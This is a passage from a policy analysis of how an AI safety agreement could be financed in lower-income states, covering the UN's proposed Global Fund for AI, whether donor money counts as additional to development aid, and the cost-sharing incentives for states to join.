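Guterres submitted the report in July 2025. The next month, the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Dialogue's agenda includes gaps in capacity, but with a view to "leveraging existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms", according to the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), the record of a session in Geneva. Because the fund did not yet exist, this wording gave its supporters little to build on. A later UN review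 of digital policy, known as WSIS+20, led to another modest task. According to the UN AI Hub, the review called on a UN working group to map the training and other AI support that UN bodies already offer.

Guterres named his $3 billion target, the top of the range in his report, at the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the sum is less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. This is true only of the few companies with annual sales of more than $300 billion. They could afford it, but nothing obliges them to pay. The South Asian Herald (2026) described his call as encouraged by the General Assembly, which falls well short of a decision to create the fund or a budget for it.

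The Global Dialogue in July did not produce such a decision either. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* mentions calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. But the four areas of emerging agreement that UN ODET lists do not include a fund.

Another proposal in the 2025 report has made more progress. Guterres had invited governments to offer national centres that would exchange knowledge and assistance through a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the network at a UN event that September, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. It began work in Geneva in July 2026, according to a Fudan University announcement in Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. This appears to be the capacity-building network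 for which fourteen countries have nominated institutions. Governments probably found it easier to agree on because each member can contribute an institution it already pays for.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor must decide whether to keep asking for the money. The obvious occasions are the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and the review of the Compact that September.

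### Five tiers and a minimum capacity

Guterres's plan sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" based on their computing power, data, skilled workers, international cooperation, national strategy and digital economy. The table summarises the United Nations financing report's descriptions of the tiers, along with the money that countries in each tier can expect to attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
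|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Hardly any experts, unreliable internet and electricity, usually no AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy |
| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy, basic computing in universities or ministries, first pilot projects | Domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or computing cluster, new start-ups | A mix of development banks, philanthropy and private investors |
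| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, national computing platforms, strong universities | A similar mix, with more private money |
| 4: AI developers | Companies or institutes that train large models | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 countries and, where appropriate, tier 1 countries, because investors have little reason to put money into them. Guterres does not name the countries in each tier, but he expects the two lowest tiers to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

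The fund would aim to give each country a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity, made up of skills, computing, data, models, a national strategy and cooperation with other countries. This means enough people and equipment to try out AI in public services and adapt a model that somebody else has built. For example, a health ministry that wanted a chatbot in a local language would need an open model, text in that language, a few engineers, and either a modest computer or a cloud account. Guterres expects the minimum to cost roughly the same everywhere at first.

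In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, the cheapest item on the list. Many governments that do have a strategy have not worked out how to carry it out.

According to Guterres, an initial $1 billion to $3 billion would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years and help some of them towards tier 2. These countries would then find it easier to borrow from development banks. The fund would close once it had met its goals. Guterres gives neither the number of countries nor the cost per country, so nobody can check the total. If the fund supported 50 countries, each would receive an average of $20 million to $60 million before deducting the fund's own costs, or roughly $7 million to $20 million a year over three years.

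The report's main model for paying out grants is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has spent more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. A national committee would write a plan with the government. Independent experts would review it, a steering committee would make the operational decisions, and the AI fund would release money as the country reached agreed milestones. With a $30 million grant, a country might receive $10 million at the start, another $10 million once its shared computers were running, and the rest when 200 people had finished training.

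Donors, UN bodies and other groups, including representatives of recipients, would sit on the steering committee. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, and its rules should prevent commercial interests from dominating. Guterres recommends "balanced representation" on the board that oversees grants, but he does not specify how many seats recipients would get or what the voting rules would be. Under the ozone treaty, recipient countries hold half the seats on the Multilateral Fund's committee and can block a decision. Lower-income states would do well to ask for the same terms before the first donors settle the rules among themselves.

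### How much would reach safety work

The body of the United Nations report does not divide the fund's $1 billion to $3 billion among purposes, so it contains no budget for testing AI systems or monitoring compute. The report refers readers to supporting papers online, but a budget for the fund is not among their subjects. The papers cover the consultations behind the report, the route from one tier to the next, existing UN programmes, earlier funding announcements and case studies of other funds.

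The word "evaluation" appears often in the report, but it refers to checking whether grants have worked. The report describes compute as something poor countries need more of. The fund would buy or rent it for them, and the plan does not mention recording who uses it or for what. This omission matters little for a tier 0 country, which under the plan would have a small amount of local equipment topped up by cloud services, far below what a developer needs for a dangerous training run.

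The minimum capacity should give legislators and officials the knowledge to write effective laws and guidelines on risk and human rights. On the way to tier 1, each country would also open a national AI centre to manage shared equipment, lead training and contribute to work on international standards. The centre would be well suited to host a small testing team, since it would already have computers and technical staff. The local-language data that the fund pays for could also help testers.

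These benefits would depend on a government choosing to use its grant that way. If the fund used the milestones that Guterres suggests for debt swaps, a country could reach every one without testing any AI systems. A ministry that moved two engineers from a farming chatbot to safety testing might delay its next payment from the fund.

The fund would also pay the wrong countries for treaty purposes. Among lower-income states, the heaviest duties under a strict AI agreement would fall on those that host large data centres or have their own developers, and these are likely to be in tier 2 or above. India, for example, is surely well past tier 0. A tier 0 country would mostly have the lighter and cheaper duties of a state that only uses imported models.

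The plan to close the fund is also a problem for safety teams. Guterres expects countries that leave tier 0 to attract loans and private investment. That may work for a data centre with paying customers, but a government would have to cover the whole cost of its safety team, including salaries, once the grants ended.

Outsiders might struggle to tell how much the fund was spending on safety. Guterres wants the fund's contributions, decisions and yearly results to be public, but he recommends that its financial reports give only overall spending. Unless the fund also published each grant's budget, a country could describe a general AI centre as safety work and nobody could easily check.

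Donors could solve much of this by reserving a share of the fund for safety from the start. In the earlier example, a shared testing unit, small national teams and local-language tests for twenty states cost $41 million a year, or $164 million over four years. That is about 5% of a $3 billion fund and 16% of a $1 billion fund. The share would be harder to defend in a smaller fund against ministries that want computers. The milestones could be simple, such as a named authority, a working channel for incident reports and a published set of tests in one local language.

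### Who supports the fund and who might resist it

Developing countries have been the proposal's main supporters. The G77, their largest negotiating group at the UN, called the 2025 report an important contribution to the debate on financing, but welcoming the report did not commit any country to contribute money. In another statement, the G77 said that talks on AI governance must come with adequate money, training and technology transfer, particularly from developed countries.

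The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) goes further and asks governments to establish the fund, which it lists under financing for AI infrastructure. Separately, the South Centre wants developing countries to build institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems" and to have a real part in setting safety approaches and evaluation methods. It evidently sees testing capacity as part of development, so it would probably support adding a safety share to the fund. However, a limited budget for "infrastructure" could easily go to computing first.

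No major donor government appears to have explained publicly why it would or would not pay into the fund, and their positions on related questions are only indirect evidence. The United States told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it opposed global governance of AI and the shifting of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). It could reject a UN regulator and still contribute, because a voluntary fund would not regulate American companies. But the United States is unlikely to be the first donor, given its opposition to global governance and its $1.5 billion of unpaid UN dues in 2025.

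On 25 November, a divided General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42. According to CNews, the draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

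The opponents' reasons had little to do with money. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The vote was not about the fund, and some of these governments might still support one. However, Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against the draft, so the opponents included many of the rich countries that would normally be asked first to contribute to a voluntary fund. A fund proposed to them in a Russian-sponsored text would probably fail.

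Zambia abstained, pointing out that nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Sending delegates to a two-day meeting in New York costs far less than running a testing unit. If governments cannot arrange money for the meeting, a lower-income state has good reason to doubt promises of larger sums.

Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI* also argues, reasonably, that a voluntary AI fund needs safeguards against conflicts of interest. The UN's digital office, which supports both the scientific panel and the Dialogue, already relies heavily on voluntary money because it has few permanent posts. Guterres hopes for contributions from technology platforms and suggests companies could offer services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. A cloud company that gave a country its first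 computing power would gain a future customer. That may be acceptable for a school project, but the company should not also pay the people who test its models.

### Money for AI in Africa

The largest announced sum for AI in lower-income states is the $60 billion African fund that the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create in early 2025, twenty times Guterres's target. The United Nations report warns that for several such announcements, nobody has clearly identified the source of the money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, it might still leave out 48 other vulnerable states, including ten least developed countries.

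The African Development Bank and UNDP have a more modest plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to mobilise $1 billion. It is moving into implementation, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). Money "mobilised" by development banks usually includes loans and the private investment that the banks' own money attracts. Such financing suits projects with customers better than it suits regulators. Neither institution seems to have published how much the initiative has paid out so far or what share, if any, is for safety.

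### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China offers developing countries an alternative to UN programmes. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its 29 founding members signed the agreement a year later. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) describes the organisation as part of a Chinese effort to win over developing countries.

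The organisation does not appear to have published a budget, a formula for members' contributions or a plan for safety testing. China could make it attractive without contributing much cash by sharing models, places on training courses or computing time.

China's public position on AI safety is more favourable to shared rules than the American one. At the Security Council in September, China called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation to keep it safe. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", CNews reports. A Chinese-led organisation might therefore take up evaluation later. But if China provided most of the funding and hosted the staff, other governments would ask whether the organisation could judge Chinese models fairly, as they might ask of an American institute judging American models.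 A lower-income state could take the organisation's training courses and still want test results from elsewhere.

### Foundations, UN agencies and safety institutes

Private foundations are in some ways better placed to pay for testing than a government-controlled fund, because they can support work with no commercial return and do not need 193 countries to agree. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) reports on a white paper by the Emirates Foundation and the office of Badr Jafar, an envoy of the United Arab Emirates, written with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The white paper lists independent evaluation among the things philanthropy should fund because companies and governments will not. More than 60 leaders discussed the paper in New York in September, but the report of the meeting mentions no pledge to fund evaluation.

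The white paper also points out that foundations are poorly suited to building institutions, which takes about a decade, because most grants last one to three years. A foundation could pay for a Swahili test set in that time, but it could not responsibly set up a national testing unit unless someone had agreed to pay the staff in year four.

UN agencies mostly offer advice and training. UNESCO's director-general said in Geneva that about 80 countries had completed or were working on its readiness assessment, which examines a country's laws, infrastructure and skills for the ethical use of AI. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the session, he also said that UNESCO had provided training and tools for more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff. An assessment can show a government that it has nobody to investigate an AI incident, but the government still has to find the money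 to hire someone.

Germany's development agency, GIZ, runs a course that comes closer to the duties in an AI agreement. Officials learn to write purchasing guidelines and to assess the likely effects of an AI system before using it, which are both useful skills in a country that only imports models. According to the United Nations report, over 87% of graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. The figure is weak evidence of the course's effect, because governments may have sent officials who were already working on a strategy, and the report doesn't compare these countries with ones that sent nobody. Implementing a strategy also doesn't show that officials can judge a test result.

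Safety institutes in richer countries have the most relevant knowledge and share some of it, such as the UK institute's testing software, free of charge. None appears to publish a budget for helping lower-income states. Free software saves a new unit months of programming, but the unit still needs engineers and computers to run it.

The table compares what each source has announced with what it is known to have paid.

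| Source | Sum announced | Sum paid | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3B target, no known pledges | Nothing, since the fund does not exist | None reserved |
| Global AI Summit on Africa | $60B | No public figure | No public figure |
| African Development Bank and UNDP | Aim to mobilise $1B | No public figure | No public figure |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
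| Emirates Foundation white paper | No known pledge | None known | Recommends funding evaluation |
| Safety institutes | No separate sum for lower-income states | Free software and shared methods | All of it, but in kind |

Adding up the announced sums would be misleading, because the same development bank could contribute to several of these programmes and a loan for a data centre is worth much less to its recipient than a grant of the same size. A finance minister who had to sign an AI agreement in December 2026 could count on free software, some training and perhaps a loan for computing. The minister had no right to apply to any international fund for the salaries of testers and inspectors.

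## Whether the money is additional to development aid

A rich government that paid into an AI fund might take the money from aid it already gives. A lower-income state could then gain $5 million for AI inspectors and lose $5 million for clinics. Money for a new purpose is "additional" if it comes on top of existing aid. The ozone and climate treaties both require additional money, but neither includes a way to measure whether money is additional.

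### The promise in the ozone and climate treaties

Governments negotiated the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990. That June, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) proposed in *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) that contributions be "additional to other financial flows" to developing countries. The treaty text that governments adopted, UNEP's *Article 10*, refers to "other financial transfers". Neither version gives a baseline year or amount of aid for judging whether contributions are additional.

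Article 10 has two narrower safeguards. If another fund pays part of a country's agreed costs, the Multilateral Fund does not also pay that part. A donor that helps a country directly can count that help towards its contribution only if it provides additional resources, among other conditions. Neither rule stops a donor from paying its full contribution and cutting its health aid by the same amount.

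The missing baseline probably did limited harm. The size of the necessary funds is described as "predictable" in the treaty's amended preamble, and each donor owes a share based on the UN scale. The sums are also small. New contributions for 2027–2029 are $120 million a year, less than 0.1% of the aid that rich countries gave in 2025. The costs of an AI agreement are not yet as predictable.

The UN climate convention of 1992 requires developed countries to provide "new and additional" resources to help developing countries comply. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, developed countries promised nearly $30 billion in "new and additional" resources for 2010–2012. They also set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020.

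*That's Not New Money* (Hattle and Nordbo, 2022) describes the 2009 promise as part of a bargain. Developing countries would do more to limit climate change, although many emitted far less per person than rich countries, and rich countries would pay some of the extra cost. If the payment came out of existing aid, developing countries would have taken on new work for money they were already getting. An AI agreement could easily create the same problem, since it would ask states that only use imported models to help control a risk that mostly arises elsewhere.

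Donors had no clear baseline for their promise and rejected the ones developing countries proposed, according to *Baseline for trust*, a paper from IIED, an environmental policy institute in London. *Keeping a Big Promise* compares eight possible baselines. Donors may have resisted because any precise baseline would have tied their total aid budgets to a climate treaty. The Paris Agreement of 2015 did not settle the matter. Under its article on finance, reproduced in Lewik's *Financial resources to assist developing country parties*, developed countries are to pay "in continuation of their existing obligations".

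### One aid budget under four tests

Suppose a donor's total aid falls from $100 million to $90 million in a year, and the $90 million includes $5 million for a new AI fund. Whether the $5 million is additional depends on the test used.

| Test | Comparison | Additional money |
|---|---|---|
| A new budget line | Last year's spending on AI funds, which was zero | $5M |
| More than last year | Last year's total aid of $100M | $0 |
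| More than 0.7% of national income | $140M, if national income is $20 billion | $0 |
| More than the donor would otherwise have given | An amount nobody can observe | $0 to $5M |

The budget-line test is the easiest to check and to pass. It does not count the donor's other aid, which fell from $100 million to $85 million.

Comparing total aid with the previous year's shows the cut, but the result depends on the starting year. If the donor went back to $100 million the following year, it could claim the $10 million increase as additional money, even though it had only reversed its own cut. A fixed starting year avoids this, but governments would argue about which year to choose. They would also have to decide whether to adjust for inflation or for growth in the donor's economy.

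The third test counts only aid above the UN's long-standing target of 0.7% of national income, which rewards donors that were already generous. If this donor's national income were $10 billion, its threshold would be $70 million and the whole $5 million would count, even though it had just cut its aid by a tenth. If its income were $20 billion, it would have to add $50 million in aid before anything counted, so its finance minister would have little reason to try.

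Recipients care most about the fourth test. If the donor had planned to cut its aid to $85 million and the AI fund persuaded its parliament to add $5 million, the whole $5 million is additional, but none of it is if the donor would have given $90 million anyway. As with the evaluation institute's baseline, this is hard to establish because it depends on a decision that the government never had to make.

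As a practical substitute, IIED's paper suggests projecting what aid would have been under business as usual and counting only what exceeds the projection. This works best if someone independent makes the projection before the donor pledges anything. But the test is lenient when aid is falling, because a donor that has already announced deep cuts has a low projection and can pass while its total aid shrinks.

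### What the tests found for climate finance

Hattle and Nordbo applied two of these tests to the public climate finance that 23 rich countries reported for 2011–2018, a total of $220 billion. Only $14 billion, or 6%, came on top of aid worth 0.7% of the donor's national income. $99 billion, or 45%, was additional to the donor's level of development finance in 2009, the year of the Copenhagen promise. Both shares fell over the period, from 10% to 4% on the stricter test and from 60% to 40% on the weaker one.

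The two tests give very different pictures of individual donors. The table shows yearly averages per inhabitant of the donor country.

| Donor | Additional to 0.7% of national income | Additional to the 2009 level |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | $148 | $111 |
| Denmark | $35 | $10 |
| Netherlands | $6 | $0 |
| United Kingdom | $1 | $29 |
| Germany | $0 | $57 |
| United States | $0 | $6 |
| France | $0 | $3 |

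Germany's aid grew a lot but stayed below 0.7% of national income, so it fails the strict test but does well on the weaker one. The Netherlands has the opposite result because it started high and gave less over time. Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden, with 2% of the group's income, provided 81% of the money that passed the strict test.

CARE Denmark, an aid charity that wants rich countries to pay more, commissioned the study. The study's arithmetic is simple enough to trust, but it doesn't establish the conclusion that 55% of the money was development finance "diverted" to climate. This is because a donor that gave no more than in 2009 might have given even less without the climate promise.

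*How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimates how much aid donors had available for climate projects. It excludes items such as debt relief and the cost of housing refugees in donor countries. The remaining aid rose from $103 billion in 2009 to $143 billion in 2021, but stayed at about 0.25% of donors' national income. Donors therefore had about $40 billion extra to give in inflation-adjusted dollars, but nothing extra as a share of their income.

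Donors reported at least $46 billion of climate aid in 2021. At most 87% of it could be additional on the dollar measure, and none on the income measure. The post calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation because development banks do not report how much of their climate lending would count as aid. It also cites a 2021 estimate by Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi that 45% of a broader total, which includes loans on harder terms, was not new compared with the years before 2009.

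These studies all found that a large part of the money was not additional, even on fairly generous tests, though none can show what donors would have done without the promise.

Donors responded mainly by using their own definitions. For the first $30 billion, each country chose its own method, and some pledges restated or renamed earlier commitments with a little money added, according to Devex's *Ballesteros*. The dollar measure partly supports donors, because they gave more in 2021 than in 2009. The think tank, although critical of donors, also concedes in its post that shifting money to climate may do less damage than it seems to, because the definition of a climate project is so loose. For example, a donor can relabel an irrigation scheme as climate adaptation without changing what the scheme does.

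Relabelling could happen with AI too. A donor might describe an existing project to digitise land records as "AI governance". The recipient would lose nothing, but it would get no testers or inspectors.

Before the 2024 climate summit, Lutz and Cristancho Duarte complained in *If we can't count the money how can we measure the impact* that vague definitions still hid whether climate finance was additional. The Center for Global Development's *Baselines for the New Climate Goal* warned at the same time that a yearly target above $400 billion would mean major cuts to other development finance unless donors added new money from their budgets. A larger target can thus leave recipients worse off in other areas.

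### What counts as official development assistance

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps the official count of aid. Its Development Assistance Committee adopted the term official development assistance (ODA) in 1969. The OECD defines ODA as government assistance that promotes, and specifically aims at, the economic development and welfare of developing countries (quoted in RTVE's *Radiografía del recorte histórico de la cooperación a nivel mundial*, 2026).

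To count as development aid, the money has to go to a country on the committee's list, which covers nearly all low- and middle-income countries, or to an approved international body. If only part of that body's work serves development, only part of a donor's contribution may count. Military aid generally does not count.

The headline aid figure counts a grant in full, but since 2018 it has included only the "gift portion" of a loan. If a donor lends $10 million without interest and the borrower repays it all after ten years, the repayment is worth about $5.1 million when the loan is made, at a discount rate of 7% a year. The donor can report the other $4.9 million as aid.

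Some aid never leaves the donor country. Donors spent $23 billion, or 13.2% of their official development assistance, on refugees at home in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Tests of additionality based on total aid are therefore easy to distort, because a donor that takes in more refugees can report more aid while sending less money abroad.

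### Whether compute monitoring would qualify

Much of what an AI agreement requires would probably count as ODA. Training officials to buy safer software or testing a medical chatbot in Swahili clearly helps people in the country. Compute monitoring is harder to classify. If a foreign company runs a data centre in a lower-income state, inspections there may mainly reassure other governments that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model.

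On a strict reading, this funding does not have development as its main aim. A donor could reply that monitoring brings investment, since a state with trusted inspectors might find it easier to import advanced chips. That argument is fair if the chips arrive, but weaker for a country that gets little besides the inspectors.

The OECD does not appear to have ruled on whether compute monitoring counts as aid. In the meantime, a fund could account for it separately. If a donor pays $10 million, with $4 million for local testing and incident reporting and $6 million for compute monitoring, it could report the $4 million as aid. The other $6 million would come from its budget for security, science or foreign affairs.

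A lower risk of an AI disaster is what economists call a global public good, because every country benefits from it and none can easily be shut out. Government money that does not count as ODA can still appear in official statistics as "other official flows" if it goes to a developing country. A separate measure, Total Official Support for Sustainable Development, has one part for money sent to developing countries and another for global public goods and shared problems. Reporting the $6 million there would make it visible without raising the donor's aid total, but neither measure provides any money.

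World military spending reached a record $2.9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026). Security budgets could afford a $300 million AI fund, which would cost about 0.01% of that total.

Keeping compute monitoring out of ODA would not fully protect aid, however, because a donor could still cut aid to fund it. In February 2025 the UK announced that it would cut about £6 billion from aid to pay for defence, The Insider reports, even though defence spending isn't aid. But excluding monitoring would let critics see the full size of such a cut. If the $5 million in the earlier example did not count as ODA, the donor would have to report $85 million of aid instead of $90 million.

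### Aid totals in 2025 and 2026

An AI fund would be seeking money during the steepest fall in aid on record. Official development assistance fell to $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of donors' combined national income, according to preliminary OECD figures. That was 23.1% less than in 2024, after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the decline. Germany narrowly overtook it to become the largest donor for the first time.

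In April the OECD expected aid to fall another 5.8% in 2026. By June it expected a fall of 6.9%, to $152 billion, the lowest level since 2014 (OECD, *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term*, 2026). *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) still used that estimate in late November. The $152 billion is in 2024 prices and uses an older way of counting loans, so comparing it with $174.3 billion overstates the drop. The OECD expects aid to be 9.9% below its 2025 level by 2028.

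These are projections, based on a survey that 23 of the 34 donors answered and on governments' public plans. Where the OECD had neither, it assumed that a donor's aid would stay at the same share of national income, so the later cuts may be deeper than projected.

Few contributions to an AI fund would currently pass a strict test of additionality. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7% of national income in aid in 2025, and Denmark gave just 0.72%. Sixteen donors plan to cut their aid in 2026 by a combined $12 billion, while seventeen plan increases totalling $0.7 billion. If each donor had to exceed its own previous year's aid, only that $0.7 billion in the world's main aid budgets would count as additional. It would cover a $300 million AI fund twice, but only if those governments had no other plans for it.

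The choice of baseline year would matter more than usual. If it were 2025, donors could return to their 2024 level of aid and count about $52 billion of it as additional. A fixed baseline in an AI agreement would work better as an average of several years, including some from before the cuts.

A fund run by the UN faces a further difficulty because donors cut their core contributions to UN bodies by 27% in 2025, while those to the World Bank rose by 6.4%. The OECD attributes the World Bank's increase to payments promised in earlier multi-year funding rounds, and it expects contributions to the bank to fall by 6.3% in 2026. Multi-year pledges seem to have delayed the cuts without preventing them. Guterres says in *Secretary-General Raises Alarm over Funding Gap Facing UN Development System* that the UN development system suffered the largest cuts of any development partner and that most of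 its funding is short-term and tied to particular uses.

### What governments have said about AI money

No government appears to have said publicly whether its contributions to an AI fund would be additional to aid. The closest thing to an official position is the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on the proposed Global Fund for AI, which has no rule on additionality. The report calls the fund "complementary" to existing UN funds, meaning that it should not duplicate their work. A donor could meet that condition and still move money from a vaccination programme to the AI fund.

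The report suggests using both aid and sources outside aid budgets, such as voluntary donations from technology platforms. But it predicts that governments and foundations will provide most of the fund's core money.

Recipients have not pressed the point much either. The South Centre supports the fund, but its statement to the Global Dialogue does not ask for the money to be additional. This is surprising after thirty years of argument over climate finance. Developing countries may not want to set conditions on a fund that nobody has yet paid into. The condition would be harder to add later, once donors have budgeted for their contributions.

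### Health budgets and the donors' case

Recipients have good reason to fear that donors would fund their own security with money from health and education aid. The OECD projects that health aid will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, and education aid by 22%. The range for health reflects uncertainty about American plans, and the OECD mostly assumes that donors will divide their aid as they did in 2024. Uganda, which had an Ebola outbreak when the OECD wrote its projections, would receive about $235 million in health aid from these donors in 2026, less than half of the 2024 amount. A $300 million AI fund would equal only 0.2% of all aid, but it would exceed the amount projected for health in Uganda.

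Donors have also shifted aid towards their own concerns before. Between 2020 and 2024, aid to Africa, the Americas, Asia and Oceania fell by $0.8 billion, while aid to Europe rose by more than $24 billion, according to a UN report covered in Down To Earth's *Official development assistance to fall for third year in 2026*. In 2025, Ukraine received more aid from donors and the EU institutions than all the least developed countries combined.

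The same case offers donors some support, however. Aid to Ukraine from these donors grew from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023, and the OECD says this raised total aid by 20%. Spending on COVID-19 had a similar effect. An urgent new purpose can therefore bring in new money, at least for a while, though by 2025 total aid was 4.2% below its 2019 level. Metering data centres is also unlikely to move voters as much as a war or a pandemic did.

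Donors can also argue that safe AI is itself a development goal. A faulty system that denies benefits to poor families or gives farmers bad advice harms people in the country where it is used. The UN report calls AI capacity "an investment in shared prosperity" rather than charity. An OECD (2026) press release includes an appeal for more aid, partly on the grounds that donors need it for long-term global security. These arguments are strongest for testing the systems that people in lower-income states use, and much weaker for counting chips in a foreign company's data centre.

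Their practical objection is that a strict test would yield less money. A donor that can spare $5 million only by moving it within its aid budget may give nothing if the rules forbid that. This is probably true, but it matters less to recipients than it seems to. Consider a state that receives $20 million in health aid and must spend $5 million to comply with an AI agreement:

- With additional money, it keeps the $20 million for health and gets $5 million for compliance.
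- With diverted money, it gets $15 million for health and $5 million for compliance.
- With no AI fund, it keeps the $20 million for health but has to find $5 million in its own budget.

The state is equally short of money in the second and third cases. Diverted aid pays the inspectors but does not compensate the country for the cost of the agreement. The state may even be better off in the third case, since it can choose which part of its budget to cut.

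The country that loses aid may also not be the one that receives the AI money. An AI fund would probably spend most of its monitoring money in states that host data centres, while donors could cut health aid anywhere. Malawi, which relies on foreign money for about 60% of its health spending, could lose a clinic so that a richer country could hire inspectors. Neither the budget-line test nor a comparison of total aid would reveal this. Donors would have to publish what they gave each country before and after joining the fund.

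A reasonable compromise would be to accept contributions from aid budgets for work that mainly helps the recipient, but require donors to pay for compute monitoring from other budgets. Each donor would also report how the rest of its aid had changed. In the $10 million example, the aid budget would then provide only $4 million, and anyone could check whether health aid had fallen by the same amount.

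## How cost-sharing affects the decision to join

Any government can refuse to join an AI agreement, and no court can make it sign. It will join only if joining leaves it at least as well off as staying out:

Own benefit + transfer + penalty avoided ≥ cost of joining

A state's own benefit is what it gains from its own participation, such as fewer faulty AI systems in its hospitals. It excludes the safety that other members provide, because the state enjoys that whether or not it joins. A transfer, or side payment, is money or help that others give the state to make joining worthwhile. A penalty is any action members take against states that stay out, such as refusing to sell them chips.

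### A state that needs $5 million

Suppose joining costs a lower-income state $8 million a year and brings it $3 million in benefits. If there is no penalty for staying out, it needs a transfer of at least $5 million a year to join. Ten richer states would each gain $2 million a year from its joining. If they split the transfer evenly, each pays $0.5 million and comes out $1.5 million ahead, but none of them would pay the full $5 million alone for a gain of $2 million.

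Each of the ten would also prefer to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. The table shows how many payers the deal can keep.

| Payers | Each pays | Each payer's net gain | If one payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5M | −$0.5M | There was no deal to begin with |
| 3 | $1.67M | $0.33M | The other two would lose money, so the deal ends |
| 4 | $1.25M | $0.75M | The other three go on paying, and the leaver gains $2M |
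| 10 | $0.5M | $1.5M | The other nine go on paying, and the leaver gains $2M |

With four or more payers, each does better by leaving if it expects the others to keep paying. Three states end up paying, and the other seven benefit for free. The lower-income state still gets its money, but all ten would like to be among the seven, and they could argue about that for years. Assessed contributions are meant to end this argument by fixing each state's share in advance. They do so only if the states then pay, and the largest contributors to the UN and the IAEA often pay late.

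A penalty for staying out can reduce or replace the transfer that members have to offer a state to join. Suppose joining has a net cost to the state of $5 million a year. If staying out would cost it $2 million a year in lost trade, it would join for a transfer of $3 million. If staying out would cost it $5 million, it would join without a transfer, but it would be $5 million a year worse off than if nobody had proposed the agreement.

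Money diverted from existing aid can have a similar effect. If donors will cut a country's aid whether or not it joins, the $5 million may still persuade its government to sign, even though it leaves the country no richer than before.

### Overpaying and holding out

Some states would join without a transfer. If the state's own benefit were $9 million instead of $3 million, a $5 million payment would not affect its decision. If ten of twenty applicants are like this and contributors cannot tell which, paying all twenty costs $100 million and adds only ten members that would otherwise have stayed out. Each of those ten costs $10 million, twice the payment. If each is worth $20 million to the richer states, paying is still worthwhile unless more than fifteen of the twenty would have joined anyway.

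A state can also exaggerate its cost. For example, two states might each expect a benefit of $3 million from joining. One has a true cost of $8 million and the other $12 million, but both claim $12 million and ask for $9 million. If the richer states offer each $5 million, only the first joins, and the richer states have a net gain of $15 million. If they offer each $9 million, both join, and the net gain is $22 million. The higher offer is therefore worth making, although it gives the first state $4 million more than it needs. Standard prices for each duty, like the guideline prices the Multilateral Fund uses, would limit exaggerated claims, but a state with unusually high costs might then stay out.

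Bargaining becomes much harder if the agreement has no effect until every state joins. Suppose twenty lower-income states must all take part, and the agreement would be worth $400 million a year to richer states. Nineteen have accepted $5 million each, payable once the agreement starts. The twentieth could demand up to $305 million before the richer states would prefer to abandon the agreement. It would probably settle for far less, but the other nineteen can also see the advantage of signing last, so each has a reason to wait.

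Negotiators could offer every state the same published terms, so that no state gets more money by waiting to join, and let the agreement start once most states have joined. Starting before all of them join is only possible if the agreement can work without the missing states.

### Why payments may not enlarge an agreement

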